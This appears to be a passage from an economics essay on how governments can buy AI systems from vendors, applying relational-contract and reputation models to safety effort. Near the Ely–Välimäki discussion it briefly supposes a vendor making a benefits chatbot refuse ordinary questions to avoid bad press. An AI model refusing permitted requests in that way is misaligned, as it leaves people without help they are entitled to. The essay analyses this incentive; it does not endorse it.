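With five bidders, the vendor keeps more than the 2 needed to motivate effort if the buyer could see that effort, but with ten bidders it does not. Even with only two bidders, the vendor keeps less than the 20 needed when the buyer sees just a noisy signal of effort.

The best policy in the model depends on how much the buyer cares about quality it can't put in a contract. If that quality hardly matters, the buyer should hold an open auction. As it becomes more important, the buyer should restrict bidding to a smaller, stable group of vendors and exclude any that perform badly. If it is crucial, the buyer should negotiate with a single vendor and keep renewing the contract for as long as the vendor performs. Calzolari and Spagnolo compare this with Toyota, which buys from a few trusted suppliers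 and looks after their profitability, while General Motors has traditionally relied more on competition. Toyota's approach costs more at the outset, since a cheaper supplier may be outside the group.

Public buyers often can't choose their bidders this way. Calzolari and Spagnolo suggest that this may explain why minimum prices are common in public procurement and rare in private procurement. A price floor protects the rent when the buyer has to admit every bidder, but the contract may then go to a vendor with higher costs.

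Calzolari and Spagnolo expect the threat of non-renewal to have the least effect on vendors that stay cheaper or better than their rivals for years, because those vendors know the buyer doesn't want to lose them. An agency that has built its work around one company's AI system may face this problem. Keeping a second vendor active would make the threat more credible, but it would also leave each vendor with less business to lose.

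Government contracts may offer more rent than the rules on competition suggest. In *Winning by Default*, Kang and Miller note that these contracts generally attract few bidders, and that sometimes the agency allows only one. They estimate that finding and processing an additional bid costs an agency a lot relative to what the extra competition saves. But a vendor that faces no rivals earns its rent whether or not it is careful, so the rent improves safety only if the agency is prepared to act on a bad signal.

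Evidence from private industry suggests that competition and trust don't always conflict. Calzolari, Felli and colleagues (2019) studied relationships between buyers and suppliers in the German car industry. Higher levels of trust were associated with better parts, more investment by suppliers and more competition among them, but only for technologically simple parts. An AI system is presumably more like a sophisticated part, so a government shouldn't count on getting both trust and competition.

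### Short contracts and long relationships

Calzolari and Spagnolo find that, to make a vendor care about the future, the buyer should keep each contract short and be ready to renew it indefinitely. A short contract strengthens the threat of not renewing because the buyer can act on it sooner.

Suppose the buyer in the running example signs two-year contracts and drops the vendor at the end if either year brought a bad signal. The necessary margin rises from 5.2 to about 6.0. A vendor that gets a bad signal in the first year also skips the effort in the second, because it knows it will lose the contract. Short contracts could discourage investments that take years to pay off, but a study of British train operators by Affuso and Newbery (2002), cited by Calzolari and Spagnolo, found that shorter contracts encouraged investment, possibly because the operators wanted to win the next one.

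A fixed end date for the relationship weakens the vendor's incentive much more than a short contract does. Suppose the margin is 8, comfortably above the minimum, but everyone knows that the programme will end after five years. In the fifth year the vendor has no renewal to lose, so it skips the effort. In the fourth it could lose only one more year's margin, which is too little to justify the effort. By the same reasoning, the vendor makes the effort only in the first year, when four years of profits are still at stake. At a margin of 5.2 it would never make the effort.

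Short contracts and small groups of bidders also make it easier for vendors to collude. They can take turns winning at high prices, and frequent auctions let them punish any vendor that undercuts the others. Longer contracts and more bidders would make collusion harder but weaken the incentive to provide quality.

In Calzolari and Spagnolo's model, collusion can also benefit the buyer. Colluding vendors earn more from each contract, so they have more to lose from exclusion, and the buyer can demand higher quality. The buyer may even prefer that vendors collude when quality is important enough and it can neither negotiate with a single vendor nor pay vendors to remain available. No government could openly encourage illegal bid rigging, but Calzolari and Spagnolo suggest that it could lawfully get a similar benefit by letting vendors bid jointly as a consortium. The buyer would still pay the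 higher price, and it would have fewer independent vendors to turn to after a bad signal.

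## How should a buyer divide its volume among vendors?

A vendor has little reason to fear losing a contract if it knows the buyer couldn't manage without it. An agency that already works with a second vendor can move its cases to that vendor in a few weeks, while one that relies on a single vendor may need a year to find, test and install a replacement. A second active vendor makes the threat to switch more believable, but the buyer must then pay for safety work at two companies.

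Much of the cost of safety work is fixed per model. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, or guarding the servers that hold it, costs about the same whether the agency sends it ten thousand queries or ten million. If the whole safety cost of 2 in the running example is fixed, each vendor needs the full margin of 5.2 that the renewal condition requires, whatever its share of the volume, so two vendors need 10.4 in total.

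This total depends on how much of the safety work is fixed. Watching the system at each office and following up users' complaints take more staff as the volume grows. If all safety work grew in proportion to volume, a vendor with half the business would spend 1 and need a margin of 2.6, so two vendors would cost no more than one. If half of the work were fixed, the two vendors would need margins totaling about 7.8. The fixed part is probably larger for companies that build their own models than for those that adapt someone else's.

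### When switching is expensive

Suppose that every bad signal is an incident that does 60 of harm. Safety effort lowers the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 6 a year to the public. A vendor that expects forgiveness skips the effort, so forgiveness costs 6 a year, or 60 in present value. If switching vendors costs 80 in retraining, data transfer and testing, the buyer will keep a careless vendor. The vendor can work this out in advance, so it skips the effort from the start.

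A second active vendor might bring the cost of switching down to 10, but paying its margin of 5.2 a year costs 52 in present value, which is a lot for being ready to leave. The buyer may be able to prepare for less by keeping its data in a format that other systems read, writing its own test cases, and trying out a reserve vendor's system once a year. If these steps cost 1 a year and bring the cost of switching down to 40, switching costs the buyer less than forgiving its current vendor, so its threat to leave is believable. The reserve vendor doesn't need a share of the buyer's business as long as other customers keep it in business.

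A buyer probably doesn't need many reserve vendors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Japanese-Style Partnerships* cites economist John McMillan's observation that two bidders are enough for aggressive competition if they are about equally good at the job. McMillan concludes that large Japanese manufacturers gain by giving potential suppliers technical help. An agency might similarly do better with one reserve vendor that knows its data and procedures than with five that don't.

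Vendors gain by making themselves hard to replace. A vendor can store an agency's records in a proprietary format, or build the agency's daily routine around features that no rival offers. The buyer has the most power to prevent this before it signs a contract, when it can still choose another vendor.

### Moving part of the business

A buyer with two active vendors can respond to a bad signal about one by moving some of its business to the other, without dismissing either. Suppose the total margin is 12 a year and the buyer splits it evenly, so each vendor earns 6 before the cost of effort. As before, effort pays only if a bad signal costs the vendor at least 20 in discounted margin.

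Each percentage point of share earns a vendor 0.12 a year. Losing a point permanently from next year would cost the vendor about 1.08 in today's money, so the buyer would have to take away about 18.5 points permanently, or more if the cut were temporary. The table excludes signals that arrive later.

| Length of the cut | Share the vendor loses | Share it keeps | Yearly margin it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
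| Permanent | 18.5 points | 31.5% | 3.8 |
| Ten years | 28 points | 22% | 2.6 |
| Five years | 45 points | 5% | 0.6 |

At a share of 5%, the vendor earns 0.6 a year, less than the 2 a year that effort costs, so it will probably stop making the effort until its share recovers. Over five years, that saves it an amount worth 7.4 today. The saving reduces the net cost of a bad signal to about 12.6, which is too little to make the vendor careful in the first place.

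If the buyer restarted the five years after every further bad signal, a vendor in its first lean year would risk only one more year at 5%, five years from now, which is worth about 3.2 today.

The permanent cut has the same weakness. After a second bad signal, the vendor would be down to 13% of the business and 1.6 a year, and it would rather skip the effort and keep the money until a third bad signal ended the relationship. Because the vendor has this option, it also loses less from the earlier cuts. If it takes all later signals into account and expects nothing from its rival's mistakes, it can expect about 37 in today's money if it never makes the effort, but only about 34 if it is careful until the first bad signal. A cut of 18.5 points is therefore too small to make the vendor careful, even at the start.

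A milder sequence of cuts can work if the buyer pays more. With a total margin of 14.9, the buyer could cut a vendor's share from 50% to 35% after one bad signal and dismiss it after a second. The vendor would earn 7.4 a year before the cut and 5.2 after it, and effort would be profitable at either share. This costs the buyer about 4.5 a year more than dismissing each vendor after its first bad signal. A buyer that can afford a total margin of only 12 would do better to dismiss vendors without cutting their shares first, and it could still forgive about one bad signal in four.

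If the buyer never dismisses anyone, the price rises much further. A vendor already in the worst position the buyer will impose has nothing more to lose, so only the prospect of gain can motivate it. The calculation for the one-year bonus then applies again, and a vendor that always makes the effort must keep a rent of at least 17 a year on average. At ordinary margins, a buyer that can shift shares but can't impose fines must accept either occasional dismissals or periods in which a vendor neglects safety.

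### Periods of low effort and shrinking vendors

*Dynamic Business Share Allocation in a Supply Chain with Competing Suppliers* (Li, Zhang and Fine, 2013) finds something similar in a formal model. A manufacturer divides its business between two suppliers after seeing noisy results, and encourages effort by promising larger shares in future. It gives each supplier a rating equal to the discounted value of everything the supplier can expect from the relationship. The rating is therefore a running record of what the manufacturer has promised, unlike the vendor ratings governments use, which score past performance.

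Under the best contract, they find two kinds of long-run state. In one, which they call "business as usual", effort is low and the relationship never leaves it. In the other, to which the relationship keeps returning, the suppliers compete in a high-effort tournament. A government could easily mistake business as usual for a healthy partnership, because vendors' shares would stop changing and vendors would stop complaining. If failures were as rare as in the running example, the agency might not notice for years that effort had dropped.

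*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti, Rochet and Villeneuve, 2010) is closer to AI safety in one respect, because it studies an agent whose hidden effort makes large, infrequent losses less likely and who can't pay for those losses. Under the best contract, the principal suspends the agent's pay after a loss, shrinks the business after repeated losses, and expands it only after a long enough period without losses.

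Shrinking the business helps in this model because the agent's gain from neglect is proportional to the size of the business. A company that runs half as many chemical plants saves half as much by neglecting them, but an AI vendor with half the volume still saves nearly all of the 2 by neglecting its model. Cutting the vendor's share therefore reduces what it has to lose but hardly reduces its gain from neglect. The result would apply better to work that grows with volume, such as monitoring the system's use at each agency.

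### Rewarding the most recent success

So far we have assumed that vendors can't pay fines and the buyer therefore punishes them by taking away business. Andrews and Barron (2016), in *The Allocation of Future Business*, study suppliers that can pay. The problem in their model is that no court will enforce the buyer's promises, so suppliers have to decide whether to believe them.

In the model, a buyer needs one good in each period and can get it from any of several suppliers. Everyone first learns how productive each supplier is in that period. The buyer then publicly chooses one, and either side can pay the other up front. If the chosen supplier accepts the work, it privately decides whether to make an effort, which raises the chance of a good result but doesn't guarantee it. Only the buyer and that supplier see the result. The buyer may then pay a bonus, or the supplier may pay a fine.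 The process repeats in the next period with new levels of productivity.

A supplier will leave rather than pay too large a fine, so after a bad result the buyer can't push the supplier's future profit below what it could earn elsewhere, which the model sets at zero. Levin's limit on the reward for a good result applies to each supplier separately. A buyer that cheats one supplier loses only that supplier's future work, because the others can't see what happened and keep working as before. If that work is worth 9 more to the buyer than it costs the supplier to do, the supplier won't believe any promised reward above 9.

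This gives a condition for effort. Write S for the average gain per period from a supplier's future work after it has succeeded, c for the cost of effort, and p₁ and p₀ for the chance of a good result with and without effort. Effort is possible only if

δ/(1 − δ) × S ≥ c/(p₁ − p₀).

In the running example, S has to be at least 2.2 a year, the same joint gain that Levin's limit required. The buyer can keep some of this gain because the supplier can pay fines and fees, and the buyer can keep all of it if both sides are patient enough.

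S depends on how much business the supplier can expect, and the buyer can't promise more business to everyone. Andrews and Barron propose a rule for dividing it, the Favored Supplier Allocation. In each period, the buyer chooses whichever of the most productive suppliers produced a good result most recently. A supplier can then expect the most business right after a success, which is when the buyer has to make its promise of a large reward believable.

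If suppliers' productivity doesn't differ too much, this rule provably achieves the ideal outcome whenever any arrangement can. In that outcome, the buyer always uses one of the most productive suppliers, and that supplier always makes the effort. The rule also works with some firms that are too impatient for any rule that ignores past performance.

One of the paper's examples has two suppliers. Effort costs 5 and has a 90% chance of producing something worth 10, while a supplier that makes no effort produces nothing. Both suppliers can do the work 80% of the time, and otherwise only one can. If the buyer ignores past records and treats the suppliers equally, the discount factor has to be at least 0.735. Under the favoured-supplier rule, about 0.63 is enough by the paper's formula.

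The buyer doesn't count failures when deciding which supplier to favour. A supplier can fail ten times in a row and stay the favourite until a rival, chosen because it is more productive in that period, succeeds. The supplier pays for each failure in money, up to the point where it would rather leave. Taking business away as well wouldn't make the punishment any worse, and it would reduce the business that a supplier can expect after a success. Andrews and Barron cite research by Liker and Choi (2004) on companies such as Honda, which respond to poor performance with intense scrutiny, extra shifts and expedited deliveries, all at the supplier's expense, before they withdraw any business.

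### How well the rule fits AI vendors

The most important assumption is that the vendor can pay the fines, which liability caps or a lack of assets will often prevent. If a buyer copied the tolerance of failure without the fines, the vendor would lose very little from a bad signal.

The rule also helps only because suppliers can't see how the buyer treats the others. If they could, and all stopped working for a buyer that cheated one of them, the buyer would risk losing its entire supply by breaking any promise. It could then give each supplier equally strong incentives however it divided the work, and a rule that ignored past performance would do just as well. Government contract awards are often public, so a government may gain less from rewarding recent success than a private manufacturer would, though informal assurances about future work are harder for outsiders to check.

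Andrews and Barron's result also depends on suppliers sometimes being equally good. If one supplier were always slightly better than the rest, the buyer could reward past success only by giving work to a worse supplier. That may sometimes be worthwhile, but the best policy becomes very hard to calculate. They argue that ties are realistic because firms can't measure quality and cost precisely enough to rank close competitors, and they mention a manufacturer that judged at least three suppliers comparable for one job. An agency choosing between two AI systems for drafting letters could easily find them comparable too.

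The model also requires each supplier to be the single best choice some of the time. Otherwise the buyer could get the ideal outcome with fewer suppliers. Two AI vendors might meet this condition if one were better at speech and the other at long documents.

Fixed costs cause more trouble. A supplier in the model pays for effort only in the periods when the buyer chooses it, but an AI vendor has to keep testing and securing its AI system between turns so that it's ready for the next one. A vendor that expected to wait several years for a turn might let that work lapse.

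In the running example, the rule also does little to distinguish careful vendors from careless ones, because even a careless vendor usually gets a good signal. The vendor with the most recent success will nearly always be the one the buyer used last, so in practice the buyer would keep the incumbent unless another vendor was better suited to the job. The rule would work better if the signal were a difficult test that a careless vendor often failed.

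### Loyalty to insiders

*Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty* (Board 2011) gives a different reason for staying with the same vendors. A buyer repeatedly chooses one of several agents, and the cost of using each agent varies over time. Once the buyer has invested in an agent, the agent can keep the proceeds. Andrews and Barron point out that the agents in this model are short of cash, so the buyer can't charge them in advance. It has to promise each agent enough future profit to make cooperation worthwhile.

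Board finds that the buyer should divide vendors into insiders, whom it uses whenever that is efficient, and outsiders, whom it sometimes passes over even though they would be cheaper. The buyer already owes the insiders their rents, and using an outsider would mean promising another one. According to Andrews and Barron, this bias toward insiders arises even if the buyer can commit to its promises, whereas their own rule is useful only because the buyer can't.

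Suppose the buyer in the running example drops vendors after bad signals and also has a 10% chance each year of leaving a vendor with a perfect record for a cheaper one. The vendor then has less reason to invest in keeping the contract. Its discount factor effectively falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the necessary margin rises from 5.2 to 7.7. The cheaper vendors would have to save the buyer more than 2.5 a year on average to make up for the higher margin.

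Board's model and the favoured-supplier rule both lead to loyalty, but they differ on how the buyer should treat a vendor that has just failed. Andrews and Barron would keep the vendor and make it pay. Under the renewal rule, the buyer drops the vendor because it can't pay, and Biais and his co-authors would eventually shrink it for the same reason. A government could reasonably fine a rich developer and keep buying from it, but put a small vendor at risk of dismissal. Procurement rules that require equal treatment might make this difficult.

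### Competitive bidding or a single source

*Competition or Compensation* (Taylor and Wiggins, 1997) compares two ways to buy parts when the buyer can't enforce quality in court. Under what it calls the American system, the buyer asks for bids on every order, inspects some deliveries at random and refuses to pay for bad ones. Suppliers make no profit on average. Under the Japanese system, the buyer places small, frequent orders with one supplier and relies on the threat of non-renewal instead of inspections.

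In 1986, General Motors dealt with more than 5,000 potential suppliers for its North American production, while Toyota dealt with fewer than 250 for its production in Japan. General Motors dealt with more partly because it made more of its own components and so bought more raw materials and basic parts.

In the model, the buyer should use the Japanese system if setting up and delivering an order costs less than half as much as an inspection, and the American system if it costs more than half as much. When interest costs between orders are small, a mixture of the two is never best. Inspections work best with large orders, because an inspection costs the same whatever the size of the order. Renewal works best with small orders, because the supplier gains less by cheating on each one and doesn't have to wait long for the next.

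A tiny change in costs can therefore require a complete reorganisation. In one of their examples, an inspection costs $2,000 and the set-up cost falls from $1,010 to $990. The buyer should then cut its orders from 10,000 units to 4,950, stop inspecting nearly half of its deliveries, and replace competitive bidding with a single supplier that earns about $490 on each order. These changes save it 0.012% of its procurement costs. Near the dividing line between the two systems, a buyer loses almost nothing by keeping the one it knows.

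A second supplier makes the Japanese system more expensive, even if its costs are no higher than the first supplier's. The two suppliers take turns, so each waits twice as long for its next order and values that order less. In the same example, the profit needed per order would rise from about $490 to about $990, unless the buyer made its orders smaller. In the running example, both vendors work all year and face a renewal decision every year, so this cost doesn't arise. The extra cost of a second vendor there comes from the fixed safety work.

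Toyota and other Japanese companies use a compromise that Taylor and Wiggins call parallel sourcing. The buyer gives different suppliers renewable contracts for similar items, such as axle assemblies for different car models. An agency could similarly use one vendor for benefits claims and another for document search. Each vendor would be the only source for its own task but would know the agency well enough to take over from the other. This adds little cost if the two tasks need separate safety work anyway, but if one model could have served both, the agency pays the fixed cost of safety work on a second model.

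The advice to stop inspecting doesn't apply to AI. In the model, an inspection reveals quality almost perfectly, and a buyer that doesn't inspect still learns the quality soon after accepting a delivery. A government can't count on learning a vendor's safety effort in either way.

The cost rule also does not clearly favour either system. An agency that spends months on security checks and integration before it can use a new product has a high set-up cost, which favours large, infrequent contracts with competitive bidding and inspections. But inspections reveal little about safety effort, which favours a long relationship with a premium. The ratio of one half comes from a model of factory orders, so it would be misleading to treat it as a rule for AI. The comparison still shows why bidding without good inspections is risky, since the vendor has no premium to lose and little chance of being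 caught neglecting safety.

### When two vendors share a model

Two vendors may build on the same developer's model, in which case much of their systems' behaviour comes from the same source. If that model has a dangerous flaw, moving business from one vendor to the other doesn't remove it.

Sharing a model does make it easier to judge the vendors' own work. Suppose that, of the 5% chance of a false alarm, 4 percentage points come from flaws in the shared model that affect both vendors at once. If the buyer excuses incidents that hit both, a careful vendor's chance of a bad signal falls to about 1% and a careless one's to about 11%. The gap is still 10 points, so the buyer must still threaten a loss of 20 to induce effort, but the vendor needs less compensation for false alarms. The necessary margin falls from 5.2 to 4.4, or 8.8 for two vendors. Holmstrom's informativeness principle applies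 here because the buyer can learn something about the cause of one vendor's incident from whether the other had one too.

When both vendors fail together, they may have missed a flaw in the shared model that either could have found with proper testing. If the buyer always excuses such failures, neither vendor gains by looking for these flaws.

The developer has even less to lose, because it sells about as much as before when the buyer moves business from one vendor to the other. A bad signal reduces the developer's sales only if the buyer leaves both vendors or the vendors can switch to another developer's model. A buyer that wants its volume shares to influence the developer therefore has to know which model each vendor uses and split its business between models as well as vendors.

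Splitting volume between two independent models costs more than splitting it between two vendors of the same model, because each model needs its own fixed safety work. A buyer with a small budget may have to choose between paying properly for one model's safety work and using two models whose developers both earn too little from the contracts to justify investing in safety.

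## When does concern for reputation make a vendor careful, and when does it fail?

The renewal rule assumes that the buyer knows the vendor's type, namely that it makes the effort whenever that is profitable. Real agencies are less sure. They may not know, for example, whether a vendor's managers would test thoroughly even if nobody checked. A vendor's reputation is what buyers believe about its type. Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024), from a graduate game theory course at MIT, distinguishes reputation from the threat of punishment, which can motivate a vendor even when the buyer is certain of its type.

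After a bad signal, a buyer following the renewal rule is still confident that the vendor made the effort, and drops the vendor only to keep the threat of non-renewal credible. A buyer with doubts thinks worse of the vendor and may leave simply because another vendor now looks safer. Reputation can also influence a vendor whose customers each buy only once, as long as they can see its earlier record, for instance through a shared vendor rating.

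### What a buyer learns from a record

In the running example, a buyer starts out 50% confident that a vendor is careful. One bad year lowers that confidence to 25%, while one clean year raises it only to 53%, and five clean years only to 64%.

A bad year divides the odds by three, while a clean year multiplies them by 95/85, or about 1.12. A vendor therefore needs about ten clean years to make up for one bad one. If a bad year follows five clean ones, the buyer's confidence falls from 64% to 37%.

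How much a vendor has at stake in a given year depends on its reputation at the start of that year.

| Confidence before | After a bad year | After a clean year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 11% | 7 points |
| 50% | 25% | 53% | 28 points |
| 80% | 57% | 82% | 25 points |
| 95% | 86% | 96% | 9 points |
| 99% | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

Effort makes a clean year 10 percentage points more likely, so the difference in the last column still has to be worth 20 to the vendor. If each point of confidence brings in the same amount of future business, a point must be worth about 0.7 to justify the effort for a vendor at 50%, and nearly 10 for a vendor at 99%. Reputation then gives vendors that everyone already trusts or distrusts little reason to make the effort. A buyer can change this by reacting sharply. If an agency dropped any vendor below 98%, even the most trusted vendor in the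 table could lose its business.

### Why effort fades as buyers learn

Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) sets out the best-known model of working hard to build a reputation, usually called the career concerns model. Nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager. Each year's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers pay in advance for the output they expect. When they judge a manager's talent from past output, they allow for the effort they expect managers to make. A manager who worked less than expected would therefore look less talented and be paid less later, so managers have a reason to keep working even though their effort doesn't mislead employers.

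This incentive weakens as the record grows. Suppose employers are initially as uncertain about talent as they are about one year's luck. An extra unit of output in the first year then raises pay by half a unit in the second year, a third in the third, and so on, because each new result dilutes the old ones. At a discount factor of 0.9, these increases are worth about 1.6 units in total. An extra unit in the tenth year is worth only about 0.5 in later pay, and one in the twentieth about 0.3. Eventually employers know the manager's talent almost exactly, and effort falls towards zero. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model but left its results qualitatively the same.

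Effort can last if talent keeps changing, because employers then always have something to learn about it. Holmstrom finds that effort settles at a steady level, which is closer to the efficient level when the manager is more patient, talent changes more and luck matters less.

AI vendors seem to fit this version better, since they replace their models every few months and their staff and managers also change. But a vendor gains from a good record only if buyers think it still applies to the next model. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) describes a model of this by Mailath and Samuelson. A firm knows whether it is competent or inept, and each period there is some chance that its type is redrawn at random. If the type never changes, the competent firm makes no effort in any equilibrium where firms don't randomize. If the type is redrawn every period, past quality doesn't predict future quality,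 so the firm again has no reason to make an effort. Between these extremes, if effort costs the firm little enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always makes the effort. But there is also one in which customers expect no effort and pay nothing extra for a good reputation, so the firm makes none.

An AI vendor is probably somewhere between the extremes, because much the same people build and test each new model. But if an agency treated every release as an unknown product, the vendor would gain nothing from having been careful with the previous one. The agency could preserve the incentive by keeping one record of how the vendor tests all its models and how it discloses and fixes problems.

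### Passing for a careful vendor

A vendor may also invest in safety so that buyers will take it for one that always does. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, studied what a firm can gain this way. Suppose each customer buys only once and thinks there is at least a small chance that the firm is committed to testing thoroughly no matter what. A self-interested firm can copy a committed one by testing just as thoroughly. While customers expect neglect, its results will tend to be better than they expected, and they will become more confident that it is committed. That confidence cannot rise above 100%, so customers eventually expect careful work, even if they never learn why the firm does it.

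A patient enough firm therefore earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it could by publicly binding itself to test thoroughly. This result requires that careful and careless work lead to different outcomes over time. The running example meets that condition, but the vendor may have to wait decades for the reward. If customers start out 1% confident that the vendor is careful and pay extra only once they are 80% confident, a vendor with nothing but clean years would need 54 of them. With the usual number of false alarms, a careful vendor would need about 118 years on average, or 27 if customers started at 50%. At a discount factor of 0.9, a premium that distant is worth almost nothing. A vendor that produced dozens of equally informative results a year could earn the premium much sooner.

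The result is also weaker when the customer is a government agency that comes back every year. The agency may suspect that the vendor will stop being careful once it wins the large contract, and careful work during the pilot can't disprove this. Wolitzky explains that noisy signals can restore the result, because chance events put the two sides in many different situations and the buyer learns how the vendor behaves in each. But this requires a vendor much more patient than the buyer, which rules out most startups.

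*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that reputation of this kind doesn't last. In its leading example, a firm earns 2 a period if it makes the effort and customers trust it, 3 if it cheats customers who trust it, and 1 if there is neither effort nor trust. Suppose good signals arrive 95% of the time with effort and 85% without, as in the running example. If customers know the firm is self-interested, it can average at most 1.5 a period, however patient it is, because customers have to react to false alarms. If they think it might be committed to making the effort, a very patient firm can expect to average close to 2.

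After a long good record, however, one bad signal hardly changes anyone's mind, as the last row of the table shows, so the firm can occasionally skimp on effort with little damage to its reputation. Each lapse makes bad signals slightly more common, and customers eventually learn from them that the firm was never committed. Cripps and colleagues prove that this happens at any discount factor, provided that the firm's type never changes, every signal can occur with or without effort, and the firm would rather cheat if it had only one period to consider. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns what the firm expects at the start to earn overall, because a patient firm can earn most of that before it loses its reputation.

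Cripps and colleagues suggest that in models where reputation lasts, something has to keep renewing customers' doubts. Changes of management could do this at an AI vendor. Customers' short memories also sustain reputation, but less usefully. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers see only the most recent periods. The firm exploits its customers' trust whenever its record over those periods is clean, and then has to earn the trust back. A buyer that deletes vendors' records after a few years might cause the same cycle.

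### When the news is mostly bad

Serious failures of AI systems become news, but a year without one rarely does. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) compares how good and bad news affect a firm's investment. In its model, a product is either good or bad, and its quality can change only when a random event occurs. The product is more likely to be good after the event if the firm is investing at that moment. Customers can't see the investment or the quality, so they judge from occasional news how likely the product is to be good, and pay accordingly.

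If the only news is a breakthrough that a bad product could never achieve, firms with a low reputation invest and firms with a high one don't. A breakthrough lifts any firm's reputation to the top, so firms at the bottom gain the most from one. If the only news is a breakdown that a good product could never have, firms with a high reputation invest because a breakdown would destroy that reputation, while firms with a low one have little to lose. After a breakdown, a firm never invests again.

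This prediction for trusted firms differs from that of Cripps and colleagues, who expect them to become careless, because the two results depend on how much a single failure proves. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a breakdown proves that the product is bad, whereas a bad signal in the running example could easily be a false alarm. AI incidents are usually more like the bad signal, but an agency could make them stronger evidence by finding out what caused each one. Suppose an inquiry finds gross neglect at a careless vendor in 10% of years but wrongly finds it at a careful one in only 0.1%. Such a finding would lower confidence that a vendor is careful from 99% to about 50%, whereas the bad signal in the table lowers it only to 97%.

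A vendor with a bad reputation may see no point in improving if buyers hear only about failures. Based on the model, buyers could give it a source of good news, such as a demanding test that careless vendors rarely pass. They would still need incident reports, because good news alone would weaken the incentive to be careful for vendors with high reputations.

When a vendor releases models often, safety work done today soon shows up in a new model, but that model may be replaced before buyers have learned much about it. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a firm invests if the rate of updates times the value of having a good product exceeds the cost of investing. Faster updates can reduce that value because a good product stays good for less time, so they don't always strengthen the incentive to invest.

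### When looking careful leads to worse decisions

In these models, a vendor that wants to look careful does so by being careful. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, construct a case where the wish to look good destroys all the value of the relationship. In Wolitzky's account, each car brought to a mechanic needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what is best for the customer, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not which ones the cars needed.

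After enough engine replacements in a row, nobody will hire the mechanic. Suppose the limit is 100 and an honest mechanic has replaced 99 engines, all of which needed replacing. If the next car also needs a new engine, he is tempted to do a tune-up instead, because that would prove he isn't the dishonest kind. Customers foresee this and stay away after 99 replacements. But then the 99th replacement would ruin him, so he faces the same temptation after 98, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, back to the first.

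Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth −2. If a mechanic could count on being hired from then on once he had proved his honesty, nobody would hire him in the first place if the discount factor were above 0.75. This holds even if customers think he is very unlikely to be dishonest.

An AI vendor faces a similar temptation when it discovers a flaw in a system already in use. The right decision may be to report the flaw and take the system offline for a week. Careless vendors have to do this more often, so an agency that sees only the outages may treat each one as evidence of carelessness. A careful vendor that has already had two outages then has a reason not to report a third flaw. A vendor might also protect its reputation by making a benefits chatbot refuse ordinary questions, because a harmful answer could make the news and a needless refusal probably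 wouldn't.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) identifies the conditions behind the result. Customers must be free to stay away, and any behaviour good enough to attract them must sometimes produce signals that make the firm look bad. The problem disappears if customers think it likely enough that the firm always does the right thing regardless of its reputation. With the payoffs above, a probability above one third would be enough. An agency could also weaken the temptation by checking whether each outage was justified and not counting justified ones against the vendor.

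Ely and Välimäki find that these losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-term goals. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, are less optimistic. In their model, a client repeatedly decides whether to pay for another trial of an expert, who may or may not be competent. A competent expert sometimes has a good project and sometimes a risky one that would lose the client money on average. The expert wants to keep the client for as long as possible and bears none of the cost of failure, so even a competent expert runs risky projects, hoping for a success that would prove its ability.

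If trials are worthwhile for the client only when the expert holds back from some of these projects, the client never tries the expert. This can happen even when the client is almost certain that the expert is competent. The only exception is when both sides expect the relationship to end once the expert has proved itself, since this removes the reward for doing so. An AI vendor on a pilot contract might similarly release an impressive feature before testing it properly. The vendor would have less reason to do this if it shared the cost of failures, unlike the expert in the model.

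Despite these cases, reputation may restrain some experts whose work customers can't judge. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used data from the German Automobile Association's nationwide field study of garages. It found that garages had more incentive to overcharge if they cared little about their reputation or were in serious financial trouble. Garages that care about reputation may differ in other ways too, and overcharging for a repair is not the same as neglecting safety. But the result on finances fits the theory, because a company close to failure has little future business to protect.

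### When one vendor's accident harms them all

An agency that knows little about an individual vendor will judge it partly by the industry's record. Suppose ten vendors sell AI systems to the government, and each loses 3 in future business after an incident at any one of them. An incident then costs the industry 30, more than the 20 needed to make a vendor careful. But the vendor responsible loses only 3 of that, so it skips the effort.

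*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) was the first paper to model a group's reputation as the combined result of its members' behaviour. Group and individual reputations both matter only if people know something, but not everything, about each member's record. Vendors would have no reason to protect the group's good name if buyers knew nothing about individual vendors, and buyers would have no reason to judge a vendor by its group if they knew everything about that vendor.

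Tirole applies the idea to corruption. In his model, some people are always honest, some are always dishonest, and the rest cheat when they benefit from it. An employer offers a valuable task to people it trusts, and a less valuable task, where cheating does less harm, to people it doesn't. Similarly, an agency might let an AI vendor it trusts help decide benefits claims and let others only draft letters.

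In this model, a temporary rise in the gain from cheating can permanently damage a group's reputation. People who cheat during the rise have tainted records, so they have less reason to be honest afterwards. Newcomers can't prove that they weren't among the cheaters, so employers distrust them too. If people leave the group slowly enough, newcomers would have to wait too long for trust to make honesty worthwhile, so they cheat as well. Later newcomers face the same suspicion, even after all the original cheaters have left. A single period of strict enforcement doesn't end the cycle, because employers regain trust only after several periods without corruption. Tirole presents this as an example rather than a general result.

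A race to release AI products one year could leave agencies suspicious of every vendor for years, including careful ones that entered the market later. An agency that could tell careful vendors from careless ones would have less reason to punish the careful ones for others' failures. To do that, it would need evidence about individual companies that a careless rival couldn't easily produce.

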